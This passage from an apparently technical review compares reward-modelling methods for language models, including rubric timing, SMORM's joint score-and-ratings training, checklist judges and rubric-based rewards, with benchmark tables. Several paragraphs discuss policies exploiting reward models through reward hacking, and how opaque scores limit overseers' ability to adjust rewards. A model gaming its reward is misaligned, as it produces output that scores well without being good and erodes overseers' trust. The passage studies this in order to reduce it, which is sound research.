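Most of the gain came from pairwise comparisons in fiction and from introducing the criteria gradually in health. Motwani and colleagues suggest that absolute scores already work fairly well in health because its criteria are easier to check. Three professional annotators preferred the new fiction model to the original in 70.5% of comparisons.

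The researchers chose all the criteria before training, so this method cannot discover a missing concern. The results do suggest that the timing of a criterion affects what the policy learns from it. Fan and Yoon found something similar when they retrained a model from the start with MetaRubric's final rubric. The retrained model scored 9.0 on hard HealthBench questions, compared with 13.0 when the rubric changed during training and 8.8 for the untrained model.

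### Training one score and several ratings together

A reward model can learn an overall score and several named ratings at the same time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attach two small output layers, or heads, to one language model. The single-score head learns from preference pairs, and the multi-attribute head learns from ratings of qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Their joint model, SMORM, minimises

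$$-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(r_s(x,y_c)-r_s(x,y_r)\big)+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{r}_m(x,y)-\mathbf{a}\rVert^2$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $r_s$ is the single score, $\mathbf{r}_m$ contains the predicted ratings and $\mathbf{a}$ the true ones. Both heads shape the shared network, so each can benefit from the other's data.

The main theorem is that, for every response,

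$$\bar r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where $\bar r_m$ is the average predicted rating, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants that are not negative. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, a response with a single score of 6 must have an average rating of at least 2. The key assumption is that the properties that separate chosen from rejected responses also go with higher ratings overall. That is usually reasonable, but it could fail if people prefer short answers while the average counts verbosity as a positive quality.

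The guarantee is also informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small. The theorem assumes that the network's internal values are bounded, which limits both scores, so the inequality always holds for a large enough $\varepsilon$. Even with a small $\varepsilon$, the guarantee covers only the average of the predicted ratings, so a high rating for coherence could offset a low one for correctness.

The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues optimised a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. They used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on far more preferences, as the measure of true quality. The ratings covered only responses already in the preference data, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra responses.

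The SMORM paper first averaged the scores of two separately trained reward models, one that gives a single score and one that rates multiple attributes. During reinforcement learning, quality rose steadily with this combined reward. But using it to pick the best of many responses gave worse results than using the single score alone. The bottleneck was the multi-attribute model, which was weak because ratings are harder to collect than preferences. SMORM did better than the alternatives in both tests.

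Joint training also made both heads more accurate. The table shows RewardBench scores for a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on 40,000 preference pairs and about 20,000 rated responses.

| Head | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Average of ratings | 55.8 | 65.4 |

After joint training, the single score alone resisted reward hacking about as well as the average of both heads. The protection therefore came from learning about named qualities, and the final reward did not need to be made up of them. A developer could train with ratings and then use only an opaque score, which would make the reward more robust but give overseers nothing to adjust. The benefit may also depend on the base model, since conventional reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter model showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts.

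### Few matched comparisons

Few studies replace a single score with a modular reward while keeping everything else the same. The checklist study comes fairly close. It used one 72-billion-parameter judge to choose between the responses in each pair, either with a checklist or by giving one overall score, and then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the chosen responses. Skywork is a conventional reward model. Both benchmarks in the table test instruction following.

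| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The checklist made a clear difference with the same judge, but Skywork did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, so the advantage did not extend to every kind of request. The checklist also used more computation, because the judge produced 25 scores for each checklist item but only 25 for a whole response without a checklist. The training used a fixed set of responses, which gives a policy less opportunity to find new exploits than reinforcement learning does.

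*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning comparison that changed only the reward and kept the starting policy and training data the same. The average over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with a rubric that scored responses individually, and 71.3 with one that compared them in pairs. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from comparing responses in pairs. One benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total gain.

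The rubric system used a 235-billion-parameter judge, so its advantage could also come from using a more capable model. With both kinds of reward built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, the rubric system averaged 82.6 on four tests of judgement, against 77.6 for the conventional one. It was ahead on two tests and about 3 points behind on the other two. This comparison matches model size, but the conventional model was trained on 26 million preference pairs, while the rubric judge had no special training. It also measures accuracy on fixed responses, and a reward model that does well on those can still fail once a policy is optimised against it.

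The ProRubric experiment is the closest match in data, judge and training method. In it, a single overall score based on the full list of criteria gave much better results than adding up separate grades. This agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' result with overall ratings. In both cases the judge still read the criteria, so neither result shows how a reward model without a list would have done.

A fairer test would use the same base model, human labels and computing budget for both kinds of reward. Researchers would then train policies against each reward until quality stopped improving, and have people who had not seen the criteria compare the results.
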